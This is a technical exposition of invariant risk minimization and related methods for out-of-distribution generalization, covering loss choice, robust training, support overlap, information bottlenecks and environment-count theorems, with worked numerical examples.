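In regression, the label is a number and the aim is to predict its value, so the size of the prediction matters in itself. Let $Y = X_{inv} + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and consider the prediction $X_{inv} + w_{spu}X_{spu}$. In an environment where $X_{spu}$ always equals $t$, its average squared loss is

$$\sigma^2 + w_{spu}^2\,t^2.$$

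The squared loss grows without bound as $t$ grows. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a spurious weight of 0.1, it is 1.01 at $t = 1$ and 101 at $t = 100$. An error rate, by contrast, cannot exceed 1. Even a small weight on a bounded feature adds to the squared loss whenever $t$ is not zero, so no range of weights is harmless.

Training environments are more informative in regression too. Ahuja and colleagues reuse an example from Arjovsky and colleagues in which $X_{spu}$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The best weights on $(X_{inv}, X_{spu})$ are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ in an environment with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$ in one with $\sigma^2 = 2$. No single pair of weights is best in both, so IRM's constraint rules out using the two features together. The guarantee Arjovsky and colleagues proved for linear regression relies on such differences. The cow-and-camel example has none,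 because the same classifiers have zero error in every environment.

### A failure of confidence

The choice of loss also affects how to read reported failures of IRM. In the earlier two-bit example, the ERM solution followed the colour and was wrong on 90% of test inputs. Kamath and colleagues give a second example in which the shape is more reliable. The shape bit $X_1$ disagrees with the label with probability 0.1 in every environment, while the colour bit $X_2$ disagrees with probability 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments and 0.9 in testing.

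One comparison covers ERM, IRM and a linear version of IRM, which underlies the practical method IRMv1. Full IRM requires that no function of the representation's output have a lower loss than the predictor in any training environment. The linear version requires only that multiplying the output by a constant cannot lower the loss. This weaker constraint allows predictors that use the colour, and one of them has a lower training loss than the predictor based on shape alone.

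The table gives each method's score when $X_1 = +1$. When $X_1 = -1$, the scores have the opposite sign. The squared loss here is half the squared difference between score and label.

| Method | Score if the bits agree | Score if they disagree | Test squared loss | Test error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

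The paper reports a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but the scores it lists give 0.30. The other two losses match their scores. Linear IRM has the highest test loss of the three, and the paper presents this as a case where linear IRM generalizes worse than ERM.

All three scores always have the sign of $X_1$, so the three methods make the same yes-or-no predictions. Each has an error rate of 0.10, the error floor, in every environment. They differ only in confidence. A score $s$ corresponds to a probability of $(1+s)/2$ that the label is $+1$. In the test environment, linear IRM is about 98% confident in the shape when the bits agree, although the shape is right on only half of those inputs, and 65% confident when they disagree, although the shape is then right almost 99% of the time.

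Under the squared loss, the three methods are no longer equally good. In an environment where the colour is unrelated to the label, the lowest possible squared loss is 0.18. IRM has exactly this loss in every environment, so it reaches the floor, while the other two exceed it. Whether this matters depends on how people use the scores. If a hospital sends every case with less than 70% confidence for a second reading, it would send a case scored 65% by linear IRM but not one scored 72% by ERM. The difference would not matter to a hospital that acts only on the yes-or-no answer. Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022) note more generally, in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, that the zero-one loss suits classification, while the logistic loss can be better for estimating probabilities.

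### Guarding against every reweighting

Distributionally robust training, an alternative to IRM, minimizes the worst loss over a set of distributions near the training distribution. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove that one common form of it produces the same classifier as ERM when the loss is zero-one.

The set they study is an f-divergence ball. Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ another distribution, and let $r(x,y) = q(x,y)/p(x,y)$ be the weight that $q$ gives to an example relative to $p$. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, the f-divergence is

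$$D_f(q\,\Vert\,p) = \mathbb{E}_p\big[f(r(x,y))\big].$$

The choice $f(r) = r\log r$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The ball of radius $\delta > 0$ contains every $q$ with a divergence of at most $\delta$. Each such $q$ reweights the training distribution, so it assigns no probability to examples that are impossible in training.

Let $R(\theta)$ be the training error of a classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $R_{adv}(\theta)$ its highest error rate in the ball. Theorem 1 has two parts. If $R_{adv}(\theta_1) < 1$, then for any $\theta_2$,

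$$R_{adv}(\theta_1) < R_{adv}(\theta_2) \iff R(\theta_1) < R(\theta_2).$$

If a classifier $\theta_1$ has a worst-case error $R_{adv}(\theta_1) = 1$, so does every classifier whose training error is the same or higher. So if any classifier has a worst-case error below 1, the classifiers that minimize the worst-case error are exactly those that minimize the training error. Otherwise, every classifier has a worst-case error of 1. The same holds when the errors are averages over a finite training set.

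The proof uses the fact that each example has a loss of either 0 or 1. Given any reweighting in the ball, we can replace the weights on all the mistakes with their average, and do the same for the correct answers. The weighted error stays the same, and because $f$ is convex, the divergence does not increase. Some worst reweighting therefore gives every mistake the same weight. Its error depends only on the total probability of the mistakes, and Hu and colleagues show that the error rises with that probability until it reaches 1.

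For $f(r) = (r-1)^2$, the worst-case error has a simple formula, valid as long as the result is below 1:

$$R_{adv} = R + \sqrt{\delta\,R\,(1-R)}.$$

In the first two-bit example, following the colour gives an average training error of 0.15 and following the shape gives 0.25. With $\delta = 0.25$, the worst-case errors are 0.33 for colour and 0.47 for shape. Robust training therefore produces a classifier that follows the colour, as ERM does.

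*Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) derives the result for a simpler case, in which the only restriction is that no example's weight can exceed $1/\alpha$. The worst-case error is then the smaller of 1 and $R/\alpha$, so ERM is again optimal. The paper also shows that randomized classifiers can do better. Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$ and two classifiers each misclassify 20% of the examples, with no mistakes in common. Each has a worst-case error of 1. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives an expected loss of 0.5 on 40% of the examples and 0 on the rest, so the worst-case error is 0.5. The proof of Theorem 1 does not cover this case because the expected loss on an example is no longer always 0 or 1.

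Hu and colleagues obtain weaker versions of their conclusion for the smoother losses used in training. If the method can represent every classifier, some solution of the robust problem makes the same predictions as the Bayes classifier for the training distribution. For restricted models with a single real-valued score, a solution of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. *Contextures* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Under some assumptions, reweighted training converges to the same model as ERM when both drive the training loss to zero.

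### Why structured environments are different

Theorem 1 does not apply to the sets of environments in theories of invariant learning, because those sets do not allow every reweighting. In the two-bit example, an f-divergence ball includes distributions that give extra weight to the images whose shape disagrees with the label, which raises the label noise to 47% in the calculation above. The theory of the error floor rules out such distributions because it assumes the relation between shape and label is the same in every environment.

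The allowed environments correspond to a more restricted kind of reweighting, in which we divide the images into those whose colour agrees with the label and those whose colour disagrees, and change only the proportions of the two groups. These proportions are set by $b$, the probability that the colour disagrees. The shape is wrong on 25% of the images in each group, so changing the proportions does not affect its error. The colour is right on every image in the first group and wrong on every image in the second.

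| Classifier | Training error | Worst case, any reweighting | Worst case, reweighting by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Follow the shape | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Both worst cases use the same divergence and radius, but allowing only whole groups to be reweighted reverses which classifier has the lower worst-case error. If the group proportions could change without limit, the colour classifier would have a worst-case error of 1 and the shape classifier would still have 0.25.

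Hu and colleagues propose this restriction as a remedy and test it with linear models on eight datasets, using the class labels as groups. On the adult dataset, ERM and unrestricted robust training had almost the same ordinary test error (15.3% and 15.4%) and the same worst-case error under changes in class proportions (30.4%). Reweighting by class increased the ordinary error to 18.7% but reduced the worst-case error to 19.1%. It had the lowest worst-case error on seven of the eight datasets and about the same as ERM on the other. The user must specify the groups, so the method protects only against changes the user anticipated.

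Mazuelas and colleagues instead allow any distribution under which the averages of chosen features stay within intervals estimated from the training data, and they minimize the worst-case zero-one loss over that set. These constraints alone do not keep the relation between shape and label fixed. How well the resulting classifier handles spurious features would depend on which averages the user constrains.

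### From zero-one loss to logistic loss and back

Minimizing the zero-one loss directly is often computationally intractable, which is why training uses smoother losses, known as surrogate losses. For a score $s$ and a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the logistic loss is

$$\ell(s,y) = \log\big(1+e^{-ys}\big).$$

A mistake means that $s$ and $y$ have opposite signs or that $s$ is zero, so each mistake costs at least $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Correct answers cost more than zero. In every environment, the average logistic loss is therefore at least $\log 2$ times the error rate, and an error floor of $q$ implies

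$$\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e_{\log}(f) \ \ge\ q\log 2.$$

This bound is valid but loose. With $q = 0.25$, it is 0.173, whereas the best possible score has an average logistic loss of $-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q) = 0.562$ when the features carry no information about the noise.

The inequality also means that a low worst-case logistic loss guarantees a low worst-case error. But a high logistic loss does not imply a high error rate. Suppose classifier A is right on every input, always with a score of size 0.1. Its logistic loss is 0.644. Classifier B is wrong on 90% of inputs, with scores of size 0.01, and right on the rest, with scores of size 10. Its logistic loss is 0.628, which is lower than A's despite its much higher error rate.

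Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that worst-case losses can disagree in the same way. The worst case is taken over a Wasserstein ball, which contains the distributions obtained by moving training inputs a limited distance without changing their labels. The only losses that always rank classifiers in the same order as worst-case error are positive multiples of the zero-one loss, plus a constant that may depend on the label. Under cross-entropy, which is the logistic loss when there are two classes, a classifier with a worst-case error arbitrarily close to 1 can have a lower worst-case loss than one with a worst-case error of zero.

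These theorems allow arbitrary scoring functions, but the problem remains when only linear classifiers are allowed. Le and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Ben-David and others on convex surrogate losses, such as the logistic loss. The linear classifier that minimizes such a loss can have an error close to 1 even when another has an error close to 0.

In the model used to prove the error floor, the classifier with the lowest worst-case logistic loss can be one that uses no features. Let the label noise $q$ be positive, and let the invariant features take any value. The linear score $w^*\cdot z_{inv}$ has an error rate of $q$ in every environment. But in an environment where this score always equals a large number $M$, a fraction $q$ of the labels are $-1$, and each of those has a loss greater than $M$. The average logistic loss is then more than $qM$, which grows without limit as $M$ increases.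 The same argument applies to every linear score with a nonzero weight on any feature. The linear score with the lowest worst-case logistic loss is therefore zero for every input. Its loss is always $\log 2$, and it gives no information about the label.

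## Proofs that training data may leave the right classifier undetermined

An algorithm that minimizes the zero-one loss exactly and has unlimited data from every training environment can still fail to reach the error floor, because many labelling rules may fit the data equally well. Ahuja and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 2. They also give conditions under which an algorithm does reach the floor, and propose a training method that needs fewer of these conditions.

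### Rival boundaries

Suppose there are two invariant features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the labelling rule outputs the sign of $z_1$, so its weight vector is $(1, 0)$. Every training input has $|z_1| \ge 1$ and length at most 2, so $|z_2| \le \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. A second rule, with weight vector $(1, 0.25)$, outputs the sign of $z_1 + 0.25\,z_2$. On training inputs, the term $0.25\,z_2$ is at most about 0.43 in absolute value, which is too small to change the sign, so the two rules agree on every training input. The noise flips either rule's output with the same probability $q$, so both rules produce the same distribution of inputs and labels, and no amount of training data can distinguish them.

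The two rules disagree at $(0.1, -1)$, where the first rule's score is 0.1 and the second's is $-0.15$. In an environment containing only this input, the wrong rule has error $1-q$.

The two rules also disagree in milder environments. Their boundaries are about 14 degrees apart, so they disagree on 7.8% of inputs if inputs lie in all directions equally often. With $q = 0.1$, the wrong rule then has an error of 0.162. Many other rules also fit the training data. If the training inputs fill the whole permitted region, any direction within 30 degrees of $(1, 0)$ fits them.

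This failure can occur without a spurious feature. Under the rule $(1, 0)$, $z_2$ has no influence on the label, and Ahuja and colleagues count such a feature as spurious. If the true rule is instead $(1, 0.25)$, both features affect the label, the training data are the same as before, and $(1, 0)$ fails at $(0.1, -1)$. Someone who knew exactly which features were invariant would therefore face the same problem.

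### The general theorem

Theorem 2 assumes that the invariant features in training have length at most $B$ and that a gap separates the classes, so that the labelling rule's score $w^*\cdot z_{inv}$ is always at least $c$ in absolute value. Adding to $w^*$ a vector $\gamma$ that points in a different direction and has length at most $c/(2B)$ produces a rival. This changes each training score by at most $c/2$, so every score keeps its sign. In the example, $c = 1$ and $B = 2$, which allows the tilt of 0.25 used above. With two or more invariant features, infinitely many rivals exist. Any two of them classify some input differently, so the algorithm's output can match at most one.

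The theorem's wording, that every deterministic algorithm fails, is slightly too strong, because an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns $(1, 0)$ succeeds whenever $(1, 0)$ is correct. The proof shows that no deterministic algorithm is guaranteed to succeed, since whatever it returns is wrong for all but one of the rules that could have produced the data. Randomizing does not restore the guarantee. If an algorithm answers $+1$ with probability $p$ at a disputed input, its expected error there is $q + (1-2q)(1-p)$ under one rule and $q + (1-2q)\,p$ under the other. These errors average one half, so at least one is one half or more.

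Both assumptions matter. If training also included the inputs $(0.001, 1)$ and $(0.001, -1)$, only tilts smaller than 0.001 would still fit. Very long inputs would have a similar effect, since a classifier with tilt $s$ misclassifies $(1, -2/s)$. A gap is likely when the training cases are clear-cut. For example, if a hospital's X-rays show either large shadows or clean lungs, they provide little evidence about how to classify faint shadows.

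Linear regression does not have this problem, because its labels reveal the size of the score as well as its sign. At the training input $(1, 1)$, the average label would be 1 under the first rule and 1.25 under the second. This is why the regression guarantee of Arjovsky and colleagues holds even when the test data contain feature values that never occurred in training.

### Support overlap for the invariant features

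Ahuja and colleagues make a guarantee possible again by assuming support overlap for the invariant features, which means that every value of these features in testing also occurs in training. This rules out the input $(0.1, -1)$. The algorithm still can't identify the true rule, but it no longer has to, because all the rival rules give the same answer on every test input.

Deng and Jia (2022) show in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a weaker condition can be enough. The condition is that every linear classifier on the invariant features with the lowest training error also has the lowest error in each test environment. In the example, with boundaries through the origin, this condition permits any input whose direction is less than 60 degrees from the $z_1$ axis, on either side of the origin. It permits $(10, 10)$ and $(0.1,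 0.1)$, although neither resembles a training input, but excludes $(0.1, -1)$.

The weaker condition covers more cases, but it requires that whatever fits in training also fits in testing. This comes close to assuming the desired conclusion, and training data alone cannot confirm that the condition holds.

### When ERM and IRM reach the floor

ERM and IRM may fail to reach the error floor because of the spurious features, even when the invariant features have support overlap. Theorem 3 of Ahuja and colleagues covers the case where the invariant features are fully informative, bounded and separated by a gap, and the spurious features are bounded in training.

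Its first half assumes joint support overlap, meaning that every combination of invariant and spurious values in testing also occurs in training. Any classifier that ERM returns has the lowest possible training error, $q$, so it agrees with the labelling rule on every combination in training, and therefore in testing too. Under the zero-one loss, these classifiers all satisfy IRM's constraint, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, so IRM has the same solutions and also succeeds. Some of these solutions give weight to the spurious features, but this never changes a prediction.

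Overlap for each group of features separately would not be enough. If every cow in training stood on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier that used only the background would have no training error. It would label a cow on sand as a camel, even though the cow's shape and the sand both appeared in training. Joint overlap is also hard to arrange when there are many features, since ten two-valued features of each kind give about a million combinations.

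The second half of the theorem drops the assumption of support overlap for the spurious features and concludes that both methods fail, meaning that neither excludes the bad solutions. Both still allow classifiers with small spurious weights, and as shown earlier, the error of these classifiers exceeds the floor in some environment if spurious values are unbounded. A particular training run may still return a good classifier.

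### The information bottleneck

Ahuja and colleagues propose choosing among the equally accurate classifiers by how much information they retain. The information bottleneck principle, which predates their work, recommends compressing the input as far as possible while keeping what is relevant to the label. They measure compression by entropy. For a variable $V$ that takes the value $v$ with probability $p(v)$, the entropy in bits is

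$$H(V) = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a constant has an entropy of zero.

In the cow-and-camel example, suppose the background matches the shape in 90% of the training images. The shape alone has an entropy of 1 bit, and the shape and background together have 1.47 bits. The background alone also has 1 bit, but a classifier that uses only the background gets 10% of the training images wrong. The shape alone has the lowest entropy of the representations that allow zero training error.

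The full method, IB-IRM, solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} H^e(w\circ\Phi)$$

subject to IRM's constraint and to an average training error of at most $r$. Here $H^e$ is the entropy, in environment $e$, of the score before the classifier takes its sign. IB-ERM is the same method without IRM's constraint.

For fully informative invariant features, Theorem 4 assumes a gap, bounded values and support overlap, all for the invariant features only, and sets $r = q$. It also assumes that the spurious features in training are a noisy linear function of the invariant ones:

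$$z_{spu} = A\,z_{inv} + W.$$

$A$ is a fixed matrix, and $W$ is bounded noise with mean zero, independent of $z_{inv}$. Every solution of IB-IRM or IB-ERM then reaches the error floor, even if the spurious features take new values at test time.

The proof substitutes this equation into the classifier's score, which becomes

$$(w_{inv} + w_{spu}A)\cdot z_{inv} + w_{spu}\cdot W.$$

The last term is independent noise, and adding independent noise to a bounded score raises its entropy. Removing the term doesn't change any training prediction, because the classifier was right for every value of the noise, including those that pushed the score towards the wrong side. A classifier with a nonzero spurious weight therefore never has the lowest entropy.

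For example, suppose $z_{inv}$ is 1 or $-1$ and $W$ is 0.5 or $-0.5$, with all four combinations equally likely, and $A = 1$. The score $z_{inv} + 0.2\,z_{spu}$ then equals $1.2\,z_{inv} + 0.2\,W$. It has four equally likely values, $\pm 1.1$ and $\pm 1.3$, so its entropy is 2 bits. Without the noise $W$, the values are $\pm 1.2$ and the entropy is 1 bit.

The user has to set the threshold $r$. When the invariant features are fully informative, the lowest training error equals $q$ and is the right value for $r$. When they are only partially informative, the lowest training error can be below $q$, and setting $r$ that low may force the method to use spurious features. In practice, Ahuja and colleagues penalize the variance of the classifier's output instead of its entropy, because entropy is hard to optimize and limiting the variance also limits the entropy.

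### When invariance, compression or both are needed

Compression alone can select the wrong feature. Ahuja and colleagues describe a label that depends on whether two invariant bits are equal, apart from noise that flips it with probability $q$. A spurious bit copies the noisy label with an error rate that varies between environments but stays below $q$ in training, so it predicts the label more accurately there than the invariant bits do. It is also more compressed, with an entropy of at most 1 bit, compared with 2 bits for the invariant pair. IRM's constraint can exclude the spurious bit because its reliability varies, but only if the loss depends on confidence, as the squared and logistic losses do. Under the zero-one loss, the constraint does not exclude the spurious bit, because copying it is the best way to use it in every training environment.

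Some problems need both the constraint and the bottleneck. One example would be a set of animal photographs with captions. Each caption repeats the annotator's label, including any mistake, with a reliability that varies between websites, while the background depends only on the animal. ERM uses the caption because it helps predict the annotator's mistakes. IRM's constraint excludes the caption but not the background, which adds nothing about the label once the animal's shape is known. The bottleneck then removes the background. Ahuja and colleagues prove a version of this for two-valued features.

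The table gives their results for the three settings, under the assumptions of each theorem. The regression result also requires enough training environments.

| Task and invariant features | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, fully informative | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Regression, partially informative | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Classification, partially informative | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

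Because users rarely know which setting they are in, Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM.

### Spurious features that are simpler than the invariant ones

The guarantee for IB-IRM in classification depends on how the spurious features arise. Deng and Jia reverse the relation, so that the invariant feature equals the spurious one plus noise:

| Environment | Spurious feature | Invariant feature | Error of following the spurious feature |
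|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | −2 | −3 or −1 | q |
| Training 2 | 2 | 1 or 3 | q |
| Testing | 1 | −1 or 3 | 0.5 |

The two values of the invariant feature are equally likely in each environment, and the true label before noise is the sign of that feature. A classifier that predicts the sign of the spurious feature has the lowest possible training error. The spurious feature is constant within each training environment, so its entropy there is zero, and both IRM and IB-IRM accept the classifier. This failure occurs even though both test values of the invariant feature appear in training, so support overlap does not prevent it. Squared loss does not prevent it either, because the best weight on the spurious feature is the same, $(1-2q)/2$, in both training environments.

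In the second example, the spurious feature is $1$ or $-1$ according to the label in one training environment, $0.5$ or $-0.5$ in the other, and has the opposite sign to the label in testing. It has 1 bit of entropy, compared with 2.58 bits for an invariant feature with six equally likely values. A classifier that predicts the label from the spurious feature's sign has no training error and is always wrong in testing. This failure does depend on the zero-one loss. Under the squared loss, the best weight on the spurious feature would be 1 in one environment and 2 in the other, so IRM's constraint would reject a linear representation that kept only that feature.

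IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, can have similar problems. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) argues that IRMv1 may accept a representation built on spurious features if the training environments are very similar and those features allow a low enough loss.

Deng and Jia's remedy is to add counterfactual supervision, which uses information about what would have happened if a feature had been different. They prove that this recovers the invariant features without assuming support overlap, even from a single training environment. But ordinary labelled datasets do not contain counterfactual information.

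### Over-invariance

Pressure to discard features can also remove useful invariant ones, a problem that Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call over-invariance in *DivIL*. They define a subset of the invariant features as over-invariant if it predicts the label as well as the full set in training, but not in testing. For example, a classifier might learn to recognize cows by their heads and then miss a cow photographed from behind.

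The earlier example of rival boundaries shows how the bottleneck can cause this. Let the true rule be $(1, 0.25)$, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ each be 1 or $-1$ in training, independently and with equal probability. The true score has four possible values and an entropy of 2 bits. The score $z_1$ has an entropy of 1 bit and gives the same predictions in training, so the bottleneck selects it over the true score. The resulting classifier has error $1-q$ in an environment where every input is $(0.1, -1)$. The bottleneck removes $z_2$ for the same reason it removed the noise in the spurious feature, which is that neither affects the answer in training.

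This does not contradict Theorem 4, which assumes support overlap for the invariant features. That assumption makes over-invariance impossible. Every test value of the full set also occurs in training, where the retained part gives the same expected label as the full set, and the relation between the full set and the label never changes. The objection therefore applies when the test data contain new values of the invariant features, which is also when Theorem 2 rules out a guarantee for any method.

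Wang and colleagues include IB-IRM among the methods they criticize, but their synthetic experiment tests only IRMv1 and VREx, a method that penalizes differences in loss between training environments. They gave a small neural network eight invariant and eight spurious features. They measured how strongly the network used a group of features by setting all the others to zero and recording the size of its internal representation. Some invariant features produced much weaker responses than others.

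This selectivity is not necessarily harmful. Each invariant feature had a mean of 10 or $-10$, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of at most 5. Even the noisiest one therefore had the wrong sign only about 2% of the time in both training and testing, so a classifier could ignore most of them with little loss of accuracy.

More direct evidence of harm comes from *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (2024), which studies a penalty that makes the representations of same-class nodes from different environments more alike. A stronger penalty reduced the variation that the invariant features produced within each class. Applying the penalty only to neighbouring nodes avoided this and improved performance.

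Wang and colleagues address over-invariance by adding contrastive learning to existing methods. This trains the network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same input and different representations to different inputs, which encourages it to retain more detail. They also set part of the representation to zero to discourage shortcuts. They report better performance outside the training environments on 12 datasets of text, images and graphs. However, the method does not remove the underlying ambiguity. Backgrounds also help to distinguish photographs, so contrastive learning may preserve them along with the useful detail.

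### Alternatives to support overlap

Recent theories mostly still assume some form of support overlap. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) assumes that the training environments together cover every possible value of the causal features. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* makes a similar assumption about the part of a graph that determines its label. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) allows a test input to lie outside the training range, but only if its invariant part lies inside. The problem is then to recover that part from the input.

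*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid. It considers noise-free yes-or-no rules on an infinite set of inputs, with training on a finite part of the set. It proves that no fixed amount of training is enough for every way of dividing the inputs between training and testing, even with only three candidate rules. At least two of the three rules agree on any given input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. A training set drawn from those inputs cannot distinguish that pair, however large it is. If the inputs instead become available in a fixed order, then for any finite list of rules, some finite amount of training identifies the right one. A guarantee therefore depends on how the inputs are divided as well as on the set of candidate rules.

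Other assumptions can replace support overlap. *Learning to Test* (2026), a paper on detecting instability in dynamical systems, proves that data from one set of conditions cannot determine whether a system is safe under sufficiently different conditions, because two systems can behave identically wherever there are data and differently elsewhere. The paper links the two sets of conditions through an assumption about the learned representation. Like support overlap, this assumption must come from outside the data.

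*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) covers cases where the data and a causal diagram do not determine a classifier's error in a new environment. It shows how to compute the highest error consistent with both, and gives a procedure that searches for the classifier with the lowest such bound. The method does not solve the problem of unseen values, because it assumes that every combination of values has positive probability in every environment.

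The example of rival boundaries allows a simple bound that covers unseen values. All the rules that fit the training data agree on inputs less than 60 degrees from the $z_1$ axis. If at most 5% of the inputs in a new environment lie outside that region, any such rule disagrees with the true one on at most 5% of inputs there, so its error is at most 5 percentage points above $q$. Estimating the share of inputs outside the region requires inputs from the new environment, but no labels.

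## Proofs about the number of training environments needed

Even if every test value of the features also occurs in training, an algorithm still has to identify which features are spurious from how each feature's relation to the label changes between training environments. Several theorems establish how many environments this takes, assuming unlimited data from each.

### The guarantee for linear regression

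Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for IRM in which the label is a number,

$$Y = \gamma\cdot z_{inv} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed weight vector. The noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of the invariant features, but it may be correlated with the spurious ones. Each of the $d$ entries of the input $x$ is a linear mixture of the features, and some linear map recovers the invariant features from $x$. A linear representation of rank $r$ keeps $r$ independent combinations of these entries.

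Suppose that one set of weights on the representation gives the lowest squared loss in every training environment. According to the theorem, the same weights are then best in every allowed environment, provided that the training environments are varied enough and number more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}.$$

The environments are varied enough if, for every nonzero vector $v$, the vectors $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]v - \mathbb{E}[x\varepsilon]$, one per environment, span more than $d-r$ dimensions. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so they count as a single environment. Splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable creates differences, but it may also destroy the invariance.

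The theorem requires eight environments for an input with ten entries and a representation of rank five, and 1,196 for an input with 1,000 pixels and a representation of the same rank.

Fewer are often enough. If a linear predictor satisfies IRM's constraint, rescaling it cannot lower its loss in any training environment. This gives one equation per environment. Take the earlier regression example, in which $X_{spu}$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, and let $X_{inv}$ and the noise in $Y$ both have variance $s$. For the prediction $aX_{inv} + bX_{spu}$, the equation is

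$$s\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b) + b^2 = 0.$$

In a single environment, an ellipse of weights satisfies the condition. With two environments that have different values of $s$, the only solutions are $b = 0$ with $a = 0$ or $a = 1$, and $a = 1$ has the lower loss. Two environments therefore identify the invariant predictor, although the theorem requires four. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic.

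Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that the theorem doesn't show that minimizing IRM's loss produces a high-rank representation, which would need fewer environments. They add that the theorem gives no lower bound, so it doesn't establish what happens when there are too few environments.

### The threshold for classification

Rosenfeld and colleagues address both points for classification. In their model, the label is $+1$ or $-1$, and each group of features has a normal distribution given the label:

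$$z_{inv}\mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_{inv},\ \sigma_{inv}^2 I), \qquad z_{spu}\mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The input is a linear mixture of invariant and spurious features. Only the spurious features' mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. The invariant features are partially informative, because the spurious features add information about the label wherever $\mu_e$ is not zero. Let $d_s$ be the number of spurious dimensions and $E$ the number of training environments.

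Their Theorem 5.1 places the threshold at $E = d_s$. If $E > d_s$ and the environments meet some conditions on their means and variances, every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint either ignores the spurious features or is useless because its best classifier is zero. If $E \le d_s$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss, both logistic and zero-one, than the best invariant classifier. In that case, solving IRM exactly gives a classifier that relies on spurious features.

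The construction uses a fact about normal distributions. If a feature has mean $ym$ and variance $v$, its best coefficient in a logistic classifier is $2m/v$. A combination $p\cdot z_{spu}$ therefore has the same best coefficient in every training environment if, for some constant $c$,

$$p\cdot\mu_e = c\,\sigma_e^2 \quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

These are $E$ linear equations in the $d_s$ entries of $p$, and they have a solution whenever $E \le d_s$ and the means are linearly independent.

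For example, suppose there are two spurious dimensions and two training environments, with spurious means $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and variances 1 and 2. The equations then make $p$ proportional to $(1,2)$. Scaled to length 1, this direction gives the feature $u = (z_1+2z_2)/\sqrt5$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two spurious features. In the first environment, $u$ has mean $0.447y$ and variance 1, so its best coefficient is 0.894. In the second, it has mean $0.894y$ and variance 2, so its best coefficient is also 0.894. IRM's constraint therefore cannot exclude $u$, even though $u$ combines only spurious features.

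Now add a third environment, for testing, with spurious mean $(-1,0)$ and variance 1. The best coefficient there is $-0.894$. The table gives error rates for equally common labels and one invariant feature with mean 0.4 and variance 1:

| Classifier | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature alone | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
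| Invariant feature and u | 0.274 | 0.227 | 0.527 |
| u alone | 0.327 | 0.264 | 0.673 |

The classifier that uses both features has the lowest training error but does worse than chance in the test environment. If the test mean were $(-10,0)$, its error would be 0.999. If training included the environment with mean $(-1,0)$, the invariant feature would be the only informative feature to satisfy the constraint, so IRM would select it.

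The threshold can be one environment too low when the spurious variances differ. The proof assumes that a ratio computed from the means and variances differs between at least two environments, but with exactly $d_s+1$ environments in general position, the ratio is always the same. Suppose there is one spurious feature, with means 3 and 5 and variances 1 and 2 in two training environments, and an invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1. The sum of the two features has mean 4 and variance 2 in the first environment, and mean 6 and variance 3 in the second. The sum's best coefficient is 4 in both environments, so it satisfies the constraint. Its training errors are 0.2% and 0.03%, compared with 15.9% for the invariant feature. This does not happen for all means and variances, but with unequal variances a general guarantee requires at least $d_s+2$ environments.

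### Classifiers that use only spurious features

A spurious classifier with a slightly lower training loss might still be close to the invariant one. Theorem 5.3 excludes this reassurance. When $E \le d_s$ and the means are linearly independent, a classifier that uses only spurious features satisfies IRM's constraint. It also has a lower error than the best invariant classifier in every training environment where

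$$\sigma_e\,c > \frac{\lVert\mu_{inv}\rVert}{\sigma_{inv}}.$$

Here $c$ is the constant from the construction above, with $p$ scaled to length 1. A second condition matters only if one label is more common than the other. In the example, $c$ is 0.447, so the left side is 0.447 in the first environment and 0.632 in the second. Both exceed the right side, which is 0.4, so $u$ alone beats the invariant feature in both training columns of the table.

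In simulations with spurious variances of 1, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the condition typically held until $E$ reached about $d_s$ minus the number of invariant dimensions. With 100 spurious and 10 invariant dimensions, that would be about 90 environments.

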